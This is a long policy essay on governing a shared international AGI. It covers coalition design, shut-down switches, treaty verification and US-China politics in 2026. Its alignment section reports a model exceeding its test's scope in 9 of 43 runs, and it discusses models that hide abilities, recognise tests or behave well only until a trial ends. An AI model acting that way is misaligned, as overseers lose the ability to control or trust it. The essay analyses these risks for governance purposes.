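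The argument about the median leader works best if the members have equal votes. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to become a dictator. The chance that at least five of them do is less than one in a thousand. But if one leader has 52% of the votes, that leader alone decides ordinary matters, and the chance that those decisions are controlled by someone who wants to become a dictator is 10%. The protection would then come mainly from the rules for major decisions.

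A small group of allies could also reach agreement faster. The United States kept the first Intelsat talks away from the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The Five Eyes countries already have rules for sharing secrets, whereas American export controls could make it hard to share AI technology with a larger group.

The main reason to include China is that it could otherwise keep racing. A coalition without China might not have a monopoly on AGI, and Beijing could see it as an alliance formed to win the race. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China and other competitors could reduce racing and the risk of war. Intelsat could succeed without the Soviet Union because the rival Soviet network, Intersputnik, stayed small and did little harm, but a rival AGI, even a slightly weaker one, might threaten every member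 of the coalition.

As a compromise, MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to have it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely. It could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories. Taiwan would then have little say in the project, even though it is home to TSMC, the founders' most useful potential partner.

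China would gain some votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips could be attractive while American export controls remain in place. But China would need the project's permission to train frontier models, and would have no veto or founder's vote. A state with no serious AI programme might accept those terms, but China would be giving up its chance of winning the AI race in exchange for a minority stake in a project run by its rival.

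MacAskill and Hadshar suggest starting with a few allies that have full access to the technology, then offering others more limited membership. That would be easier for Washington to accept. But if the first members had already allocated the votes and chosen the AI's goals, China would have little left to negotiate. A coalition that greatly increased the American lead might persuade China to accept poor terms, or convince it that it had to act before the lead grew further.

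### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

Even among allies, an international project might be slow or badly run. MacAskill worries that it could fall behind competitors, or that incompetence could lead to humans losing control of the AI. Involving more countries would also make it harder to keep the model weights secret. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that it might be almost impossible for a multinational project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

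Intelsat's early record suggests that an international project can move quickly. Its members signed the interim agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, and the network reached every continent by 1969. A single company managed the system and hired others to build the satellites, much as MacAskill's proposed project would hire one or more AI companies.

Secrecy was a smaller problem for Intelsat than it would be for AGI. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. AGI would be useful for both commerce and war, so its builders could not separate the two as easily. Giving only the founders full access would reduce the risk of leaks but make membership less valuable to everyone else.

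Concentrated power is a problem even if an international project runs well. More governments could object than in a project run by the United States alone. But if several regulated private companies developed AI instead, they could limit one another's power, and there might be more innovation. MacAskill still tentatively favours an international project as the best feasible option.

According to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition, he has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, so a leading power that agreed with him would have less reason to give other states a vote in order to get one.

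## Security guarantees for those who give up control

A leading power gains little from a good share of a chartered AI if it cannot protect that share. A *security guarantee* is a promise or physical arrangement that protects a party that agrees to a deal from attack, cheating or domination. Governments considering a charter have at least four things to fear, and each needs a different guarantee.

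| Fear | When the danger is greatest | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival keeps a secret project while the leader closes its own | During the handover | Inspections that expose the project in time to stop it |
| One member seizes the shared AI | Just before and after the members switch it on | Barriers that no single member can remove |
| The AI violates its charter | Once people can no longer correct it | Evidence that it is aligned, and a way to shut it down |
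| Outsiders lose their sovereignty | Once the AI can defeat their armies | A pledge to leave them alone, with someone able to enforce it |

A leading power would need several guarantees at once, because inspectors who count chips cannot tell whether an AI will follow its charter, and a shut-down switch would not help them find a hidden laboratory.

### Written promises and the case of Ukraine

A state that promises not to attack agrees only to hold back, whereas one that promises to defend another state agrees to make sacrifices for it, perhaps by going to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a neighbour's land and lose 2 by breaking a promise not to attack. It would still gain 8 overall, so the promise does not restrain it. If a third state has promised to defend the neighbour and could inflict losses of 30, the attacker should hold back if it thinks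 the defender is more than about 27% likely to act.

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, according to Polskie Radio, although Moscow kept the missile launch codes. Kyiv asked for guarantees that would have amounted to an alliance, but none of the nuclear powers would give them, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). Ukraine received a weaker kind of promise instead, and American aid for dismantling the weapons helped persuade it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

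On 5 December 1994 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three powers undertook:

- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
- not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests
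- to seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power
- to consult if a question arose about these commitments

No signatory of the Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. Even the clause on the Security Council depended on a body in which Russia has a veto. The English title refers to "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian titles, which are equally valid, use words that normally mean "guarantees". Ukrainians could easily have believed they had received more than Washington meant to give.

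The United States and Russia jointly reaffirmed the assurances in 2009. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The memorandum required the United States and Britain only to consult. They imposed sanctions and sent weapons and money, but did not send troops to fight.

Keeping the missiles would not necessarily have made Ukraine safe, because it would first have had to take control of them from Moscow, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. The wording of the memorandum did not make an invasion inevitable either. Kazakhstan and Belarus received identical assurances, as Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* notes, and Russia has invaded neither. The assurances had little influence once Russia's leaders wanted to break them. Emery-Xu and colleagues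 expect that states such as Ukraine may seek nuclear weapons as the great powers' protection weakens.

A charter backed only by written promises would have the same weakness, because the state most able to break it would be one of its guarantors. Neither the United States nor China could turn to a stronger ally, so a credible promise to defend either one could come only from the other members acting together or from the AI itself.

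Countries outside the project would depend even more on promises. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, countries in good standing would receive a commitment that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, along with a fair share of newly valuable resources. But the project would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, so the states making the promise could also withdraw it.

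### Physical guarantees

Members could rely less on one another's promises if they set up the hardware to make the charter hard to break. MacAskill's plan has three such arrangements, all meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the eight other founders hosted equal amounts, each would have only about 6% and would gain little by seizing it. If the project's computing power had been doubling every year, a United States that seized its half and lost the rest would be set back by only about a year, which might not deter a government that already had the finished model. MacAskill accepts this imbalance partly because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and its supply easier to expand, and partly because Washington would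 be more likely to join. Spreading the sites also gives spies and thieves more places to attack.

The leaders of every founding country would also have switches that could shut down the data centres. As long as the switches still worked, they would help against a member that seized the AI or an AI that violated its charter. But a host government could send soldiers to disconnect them, and they would not affect a copy of the model running elsewhere.

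Shut-down switches also create opportunities for blackmail and accidents. Suppose that each of nine founders has a 2% chance each year of shutting the AI down wrongly, whether through error, hacking or a quarrel with another member. If any founder can act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 17% a year. Requiring three founders to agree cuts this to less than 0.1%, provided their mistakes are independent. But a government planning to seize the AI could then prevent a shutdown by blocking or winning over seven founders instead of all nine.

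MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. This would protect a stored model from theft by one member, but the chips that run a model normally need its weights in usable form. A host that seized a working data centre might find the weights already unlocked. Any four founders could also block access to the model in an emergency, and if four lost their parts, nobody could recover the model.

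Putting the data centres where any major power could destroy them addresses the same two fears as a shut-down switch, without relying on the host's cooperation. Advanced chip production is already in a similar position by accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a very large share of these chips comes from Taiwan, which is highly vulnerable to the leading powers. To keep data centres visible, they suggest borrowing a clause from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that barred each side from deliberately hiding its activities from the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

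However, exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. If the United States and China both depended on the AI for protection, a state planning a war might bomb its data centres first. Outsiders with missiles could also threaten them.

All these safeguards have to convince governments that distrust one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that an adversary must be able to verify that a technical safeguard works as promised, but that the same openness can reveal how to sabotage it. They also think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than a key to their own. This favors an international site in neither country, although Washington would then lose the advantage of hosting.

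### Finding cheats in time

Detecting a secret AI project helps only if other states can still stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose judging any system of verification by five tests:

- **Time to discovery.** How long could a cheat work before others noticed?
- **Time to breakout.** How long would a cheat need to gain a dangerous advantage?
- **Ability to intervene.** Could other states stop the project in the time left?
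- **Position after a collapse.** Would any major power be worse off than before if the agreement broke down?
- **The path from here.** Can states get from the present situation to the agreement without a dangerous step on the way?

If breakout takes 12 months, and other states need eight months to discover it and another three to organise a response, they can respond one month before breakout is complete. If a new training method cut breakout to ten months, the response would come one month too late, even though inspectors were detecting violations as quickly as before.

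Inspectors can discover cheating faster if they need to check only how much computing power a site has, and not what its owner does with it. A country that cheats can still respond by training on fewer chips for longer. Inspection is also riskier for the country being inspected than it was in older kinds of arms control, because a cyber weapon may stop working once an adversary knows about it, while a bomb still works after inspectors have counted it. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to keep inspectors away from some of their most important computers.

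### An agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed recent test case is a treaty for stopping superintelligence, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

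Members would move their AI chips into monitored sites on their own territory. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. Existing models could stay in use. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made verification harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

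The draft does reasonably well on some of the five tests and badly on others.

| Test | What the draft offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | Chip tracking, and inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern | Someone must first find the hidden chips |
| Time to breakout | Limits on both training and research | The chips still exist, so a member could resume quickly |
| Ability to intervene | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, then seizing or disabling hardware | These are hard to use against a nuclear power |
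| Position after a collapse | Each member keeps its chips at home | The leader loses much of its lead, and a member that leaves lawfully must disable its chips |
| The path from here | Openness and confidence-building first, binding limits later | Hidden chips and better algorithms accumulate while governments wait |

Enforcing the limit depends heavily on finding chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. By a rough calculation, 16 of them running at half that speed would reach the banned level in about four years. A thousand would reach it in 23 days, and the chips would cost about $31 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give. A single run of this size would not produce superintelligence, and nobody knows how much training would. But a hidden site could break the limit before intelligence agencies had any reason to request an inspection.

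Better algorithms would make the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do after three years what 432 could do at the start. The transformer, the design that modern language models use, alone brought roughly two years of progress. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips, even though its drafters dislike doing so.

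The rules on leaving the treaty might encourage a member to cheat. In a commentary on the draft, MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, explains that a departing state would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters and anything else that could help it build superintelligence. The other members could still act against it later. A member that expected to leave would therefore have reason to attempt a sudden breakout, since it would lose its hardware if it followed the rules but might win the race to superintelligence if it secretly resumed training. MIRI acknowledges that a state might try this, and that others might then join the race instead of trying to stop it.

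MIRI's plan would protect the sovereignty of states that stayed out less than MacAskill's would. MIRI wants to attract them with access to computing power and safe AI applications, but states that refused could lose access to chips and trade, and those that tried to build superintelligence could face sabotage. It compares this to the treatment of North Korea and Iran. The United States and China could probably impose such rules on most countries, so their main security problem would be imposing them on each other.

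With a halt on building more capable AI, the leading powers would not have to trust that a shared superintelligence would obey its charter or that nobody would seize it. Each government would give up the right to build a more capable AI but keep command of the AI it has, so its main fear would be that others would cheat. But the halt might have to last for decades, and a country that cheated successfully would be advancing while the others were not. A joint project would continue to advance, which could discourage cheating, though its members would have to trust the AI they were building.

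Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence. They would consider lifting the halt once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious, globally monitored development project was in place. A halt could therefore be a step towards a chartered AI. It would give the members time to test their safeguards and one another's reliability.

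That step may already be harder than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, because once it could, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

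### The dilemma of revocable control

A leading power would want to be able to take back control if a charter worked out badly. But if it keeps that ability, it has not ceded control, and its rival will expect it to reclaim the AI whenever it would gain by doing so. Giving up that ability would mean trusting the AI's alignment, perhaps forever.

Shared shut-down switches offer a partial way out. They let the leader stop the AI without letting it take command, which is less threatening to a rival. How much they help depends on what happens after a shutdown. In the earlier example, the leader expected 56 from racing. Suppose an aligned chartered AI would be worth 65 to it and a misaligned one nothing. The leader then needs this much confidence in the AI's alignment before it should sign:

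| Arrangement | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| No switch | 86% |
| A switch that works in half of all failures and returns the leader to its old position | 76% |
| The same switch, but the leader has fallen behind and expects only 40 afterwards | 80% |
| The same again, with a 10% chance that someone shuts down the AI before it has proved good or bad | 84% |

A switch is therefore most useful to a leader that keeps enough chips and staff to race again. But the same resources would let it break away, so any measure that reassures the leader also worries its rival. If both kept strong national programmes in reserve, the shared AI might never have the monopoly it needs to enforce its charter.

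Switches that let members shut down the AI weaken the charter's protection of members from one another. A state planning an attack might first shut down the AI that would have stopped it. The members could prevent this by letting the AI guard its own switches, but then they could no longer stop it if it turned out to be misaligned.

The powers might instead keep the switches for a trial period of, say, ten years, and remove them if the AI behaved well. A trial would expose careless mistakes and some misunderstandings of the charter. It would be much less useful against an AI that understood it was on trial and behaved well until the trial ended.

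### How well evaluators can check alignment in late 2026

Current methods can find some kinds of misbehaviour, but they cannot provide the confidence that a leading power would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recently found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions when asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

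The test ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the result does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But a charter also limits what an AI may do, and no government would accept an AI that exceeded its powers in a fifth of cases, even if it was only trying to complete its task.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It argues that the models probably have no strong ability to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic says it could be wrong because the models might hide their abilities better or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow larger. The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to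 "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

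This was a fairly light review that relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers did not have the wider access that the company has since offered METR. More access might have made them more or less confident. Either way, their main reason for reassurance, that the AI was too weak to do serious harm, would not apply to a chartered AI strong enough to prevent war between the United States and China.

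Evaluators with better access may still be unable to show others the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive private information from Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

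Washington would have the same objection to showing Beijing how an American model works, with more at stake. A neutral evaluator could see the secrets and report only its conclusions, but both governments would have to trust the evaluator. Alternatively, American and Chinese engineers could build the chartered AI together and examine every stage themselves, but the United States would then have to share much of its technical lead before anyone knew whether the AI was safe enough to govern either country.

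## Who would have to consent in Washington and Beijing

An American president who preferred a chartered AI to racing might still be unable to deliver one, because senators, generals and company owners could block it. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Leaders negotiate a tentative deal with each other, while each bargains at home with the people whose consent it needs. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win consent at home a country's *win-set*. Leaders can conclude an agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

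### How opposition at home changes a bargain

In the illustrative race, both governments did better under a charter with a 5% risk of catastrophe than by racing, provided the leader, here the United States, received between 59% and 75% of the value. If the senators with the deciding votes are more confident of winning and insist on 70%, the range shrinks to between 70% and 75%. If China's generals then insist on 32% for their own country, at most 68% is left for the United States and no acceptable split remains, even though both presidents would have signed.

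Opposition at home can also help a negotiator. If the two sides split the difference, the leader gets about 72% with the stubborn senators and about 67% without them. Putnam takes this idea from Schelling, whose example is a house buyer who gets a lower price because he can't pay more. The tactic can backfire if the other side thinks the negotiator is exaggerating the opposition and holds out for terms that would fail at home.

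A government may also break its word without meaning to, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*. President Wilson helped write the founding covenant of the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out. The final vote, in March 1920, was 49 to 35 in favour, seven short of the two-thirds required. A state that began moving its chips to a shared site before the other side had ratified the charter would risk the other side failing to join, as the United States did.

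Foreign pressure can help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam found that some officials in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but were too weak to get it adopted alone. American and Chinese officials who want more caution about AI might likewise win an argument at home by pointing to a concession from abroad.

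### Who would lose what

| Group | What it would lose under a charter | How it could obstruct one |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Command of the strongest AI and the chance to win the race | Refuse to sign, or withdraw later |
| US senators | Influence over war and peace through laws and budgets | 34 votes against a treaty |
| US armed forces | The prospect of a decisive military advantage | Advise senators to refuse, or demand exceptions |
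| American AI firms | Their best models and the profits expected from them | Lobbying, lawsuits and slow cooperation |
| American voters | Control, through elections, over whoever directs the AI | Vote out the charter's supporters |
| Chinese Communist Party leadership | Final authority over what happens in China | Refuse, or quietly stop complying |
| Chinese armed forces | The chance to overtake the United States, and some secrecy | Advise against it, or hide a project |
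| Chinese AI firms | Their models and their freedom to publish them | Little open resistance, but they could conceal chips or research |

### Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a charter would need support from both. The Senate has rejected a treaty that required a much smaller concession. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although the United States had already stopped testing.

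A president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds requirement for treaties by signing an executive agreement or by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities. But a later president may find such a deal easy to leave. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump abandoned it three years later. Even a treaty gives limited protection, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

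A treaty cannot override the Constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief. A charter that gave an AI authority over American forces might therefore need a constitutional amendment, which 13 state legislatures could block.

The armed forces have no vote on treaties, but senators listen to them. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere only after President Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve the detection of foreign ones. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. If generals demanded similar promises in return for supporting a chartered AI, the United States would keep its AI laboratories ready to resume competing, and China would have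 good reason to doubt that the United States had ceded any control.

The US government would have to hand over technology that AI companies own. It may have the legal power to take control of their work, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and investors value the leading companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some executives want restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A rule that slows every laboratory equally can suit a cautious company, but an international monopoly would end its main business.

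Voters may be more open to international control than their leaders are. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported an international agency to oversee large AI projects. Respondents read arguments for and against the idea before answering, so their views were better informed than usual but perhaps less typical of voters during a campaign. An agency that inspects laboratories would also require the United States to give up far less control than an AI that could overrule Congress.

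### Beijing

China has fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but in practice it follows the Party leadership. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and has removed many senior generals since 2023, which makes open military resistance unlikely.

This freedom would let Xi agree quickly, but it also weakens China's bargaining position, as Putnam notes of governments that face little domestic pressure. Xi cannot plausibly claim that a hostile legislature would reject the terms. Foreign governments also find it hard to tell who in Beijing opposes an agreement, or whether Xi's successor would keep it. China has no opposition party or free press to expose officials who secretly restart a banned project.

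The Party would probably be the hardest group to satisfy. China's constitution describes the Party's leadership as the defining feature of its political system, and a chartered AI would make some decisions that the Party could not overrule. The charter could exclude domestic politics, but an AI searching for hidden data centres might need access to power grids, company records and communications that the security services now control.

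Chinese companies could gain from a charter that gave them access to better chips, though Chinese chipmakers benefit from the shortage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, Beijing may value an offer of foreign chips less than the chips' technical advantage would suggest.

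### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Their governments also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the official accounts and finds that the two governments meant different things by the term.

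In September, during talks with Chinese officials in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

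Before meeting Xi in Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The two governments then confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, since the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI.

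| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI safety, at the Shenzhen summit in November | Trump says both leaders favour "minimum guardrails" | Xi calls for more communication on safety risks, and for AI to stay under human control |
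| Military AI, at the same summit | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans should be involved | No mention in the official report |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, yet the Chinese text does not use it. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but Ukraine's experience with "assurances" and "guarantees" shows how much translation can matter in a security agreement.

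The White House did not say what would count as an incident for the incident channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

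It is also unclear whether the November round took place as planned. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. But neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions a separate session on AI or an exchange of testing methods.

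Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of minimum guardrails, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His position had moved slightly since September, when he wanted no change. But three days before the summit, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

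The understanding on military AI rests mainly on Bessent's description in a television interview. He said at one point that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave smaller operations to machines. The first version may also allow humans to be involved in a decision without making it. By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

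None of these steps lets either country inspect, vote on or veto the other's AI. They belong to the first stage of ceding control, when governments consult each other and can stop at any time. The incident channel requires less than consultation, since a government could use it only after something had gone wrong. It could still prevent a war if one side mistook an AI malfunction for an attack.

### Two views of international authority

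The United States opposes international authority over AI in principle. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. After the September 2026 agreement with China, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

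The American position allows some role for AI in international institutions. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Other countries would need to trust such a system, and governments could learn how to test a shared AI by building it. But the system would only look for violations, and states would decide how to respond.

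China is more willing to discuss common institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. The proposal covered shared rules and help for developing countries in using AI, but it would not have given an outside body control of Chinese models. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the United States and China to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

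China may hold this position because it is behind in the AI race, and a state that is behind has more to gain from rules that bind the leader. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China influence over those rules. But China's interest in common standards does not extend to stopping AI development. Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry for slower development, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

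### The promise of human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and other safeguards, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Britain would be a founder of MacAskill's international project, so its government's view matters to that project as well as to British laboratories.

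Xi, Bessent and Burnham all favour human control, but the phrase can mean several things. It could mean that people approve each important action, that they can stop the AI and change its instructions, or, at its weakest, only that they chose its goals at the start. A chartered AI might meet Burnham's demand if members can still switch it off, but it would not if nobody can stop it from acting on its charter, no matter who wrote the charter.

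The conflict is sharpest over preventing war. To stop a surprise attack, a chartered AI might have to disable missiles or computers within minutes. Waiting for approval from a board that included the attacker could take too long, but acting alone would mean taking the kind of major military action that, in Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed to leave to humans.

A serious commitment to human control would also restrict national AIs. A government that refused to let its own superintelligence fight without human approval would gain less from winning the race to build one, which would make a shared system somewhat more attractive. But inspectors would have to verify that commitment, because military software that requires human approval may need only a small change to act without it.

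### What could move the opponents

The American officials most opposed to a charter are likely to be those most confident of winning. In the earlier example, a leader that accepted the original odds would settle for 59% of the value, while one that believed its lead was safe would want 81%. If China still demanded 25%, a treaty would fail as long as the 67th most willing senator believed the lead was safe. Evidence that Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up could change that belief at lower cost than any side-payment. But it could also lead the United States to compete harder, as it did after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, when it spent more on rockets and science.

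An AI disaster could make governments more or less willing to cede control, depending on what they blamed. If an American and a Chinese model both escaped their developers' control, officials in both countries would have reason to fear the technology itself. If a Chinese model caused the damage, many Americans would probably want the United States to extend its lead. Bessent already argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

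Warnings from experts have had limited effect so far. In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety, and a senior safety researcher there gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The September summit nevertheless produced only the dialogue and the incident channel. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in global competition.

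Even a severe shock may lead only to modest agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the superpowers had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but both arsenals continued to grow. A comparable crisis over AI might therefore bring inspections or limits on training long before it persuaded the Senate or the Chinese leadership to accept an AI that could overrule them.

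Each government might find evidence from its own country more persuasive than warnings from the other. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same test on their own models and both found that the models hid their behaviour, cautious officials in each capital could cite their own country's results. The two governments could begin with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, which would not require either to reveal its models.

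Any lasting agreement would also have to survive a change of leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both remained in power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a charter negotiated mainly between him and Xi would then depend on successors who had made no such promise.
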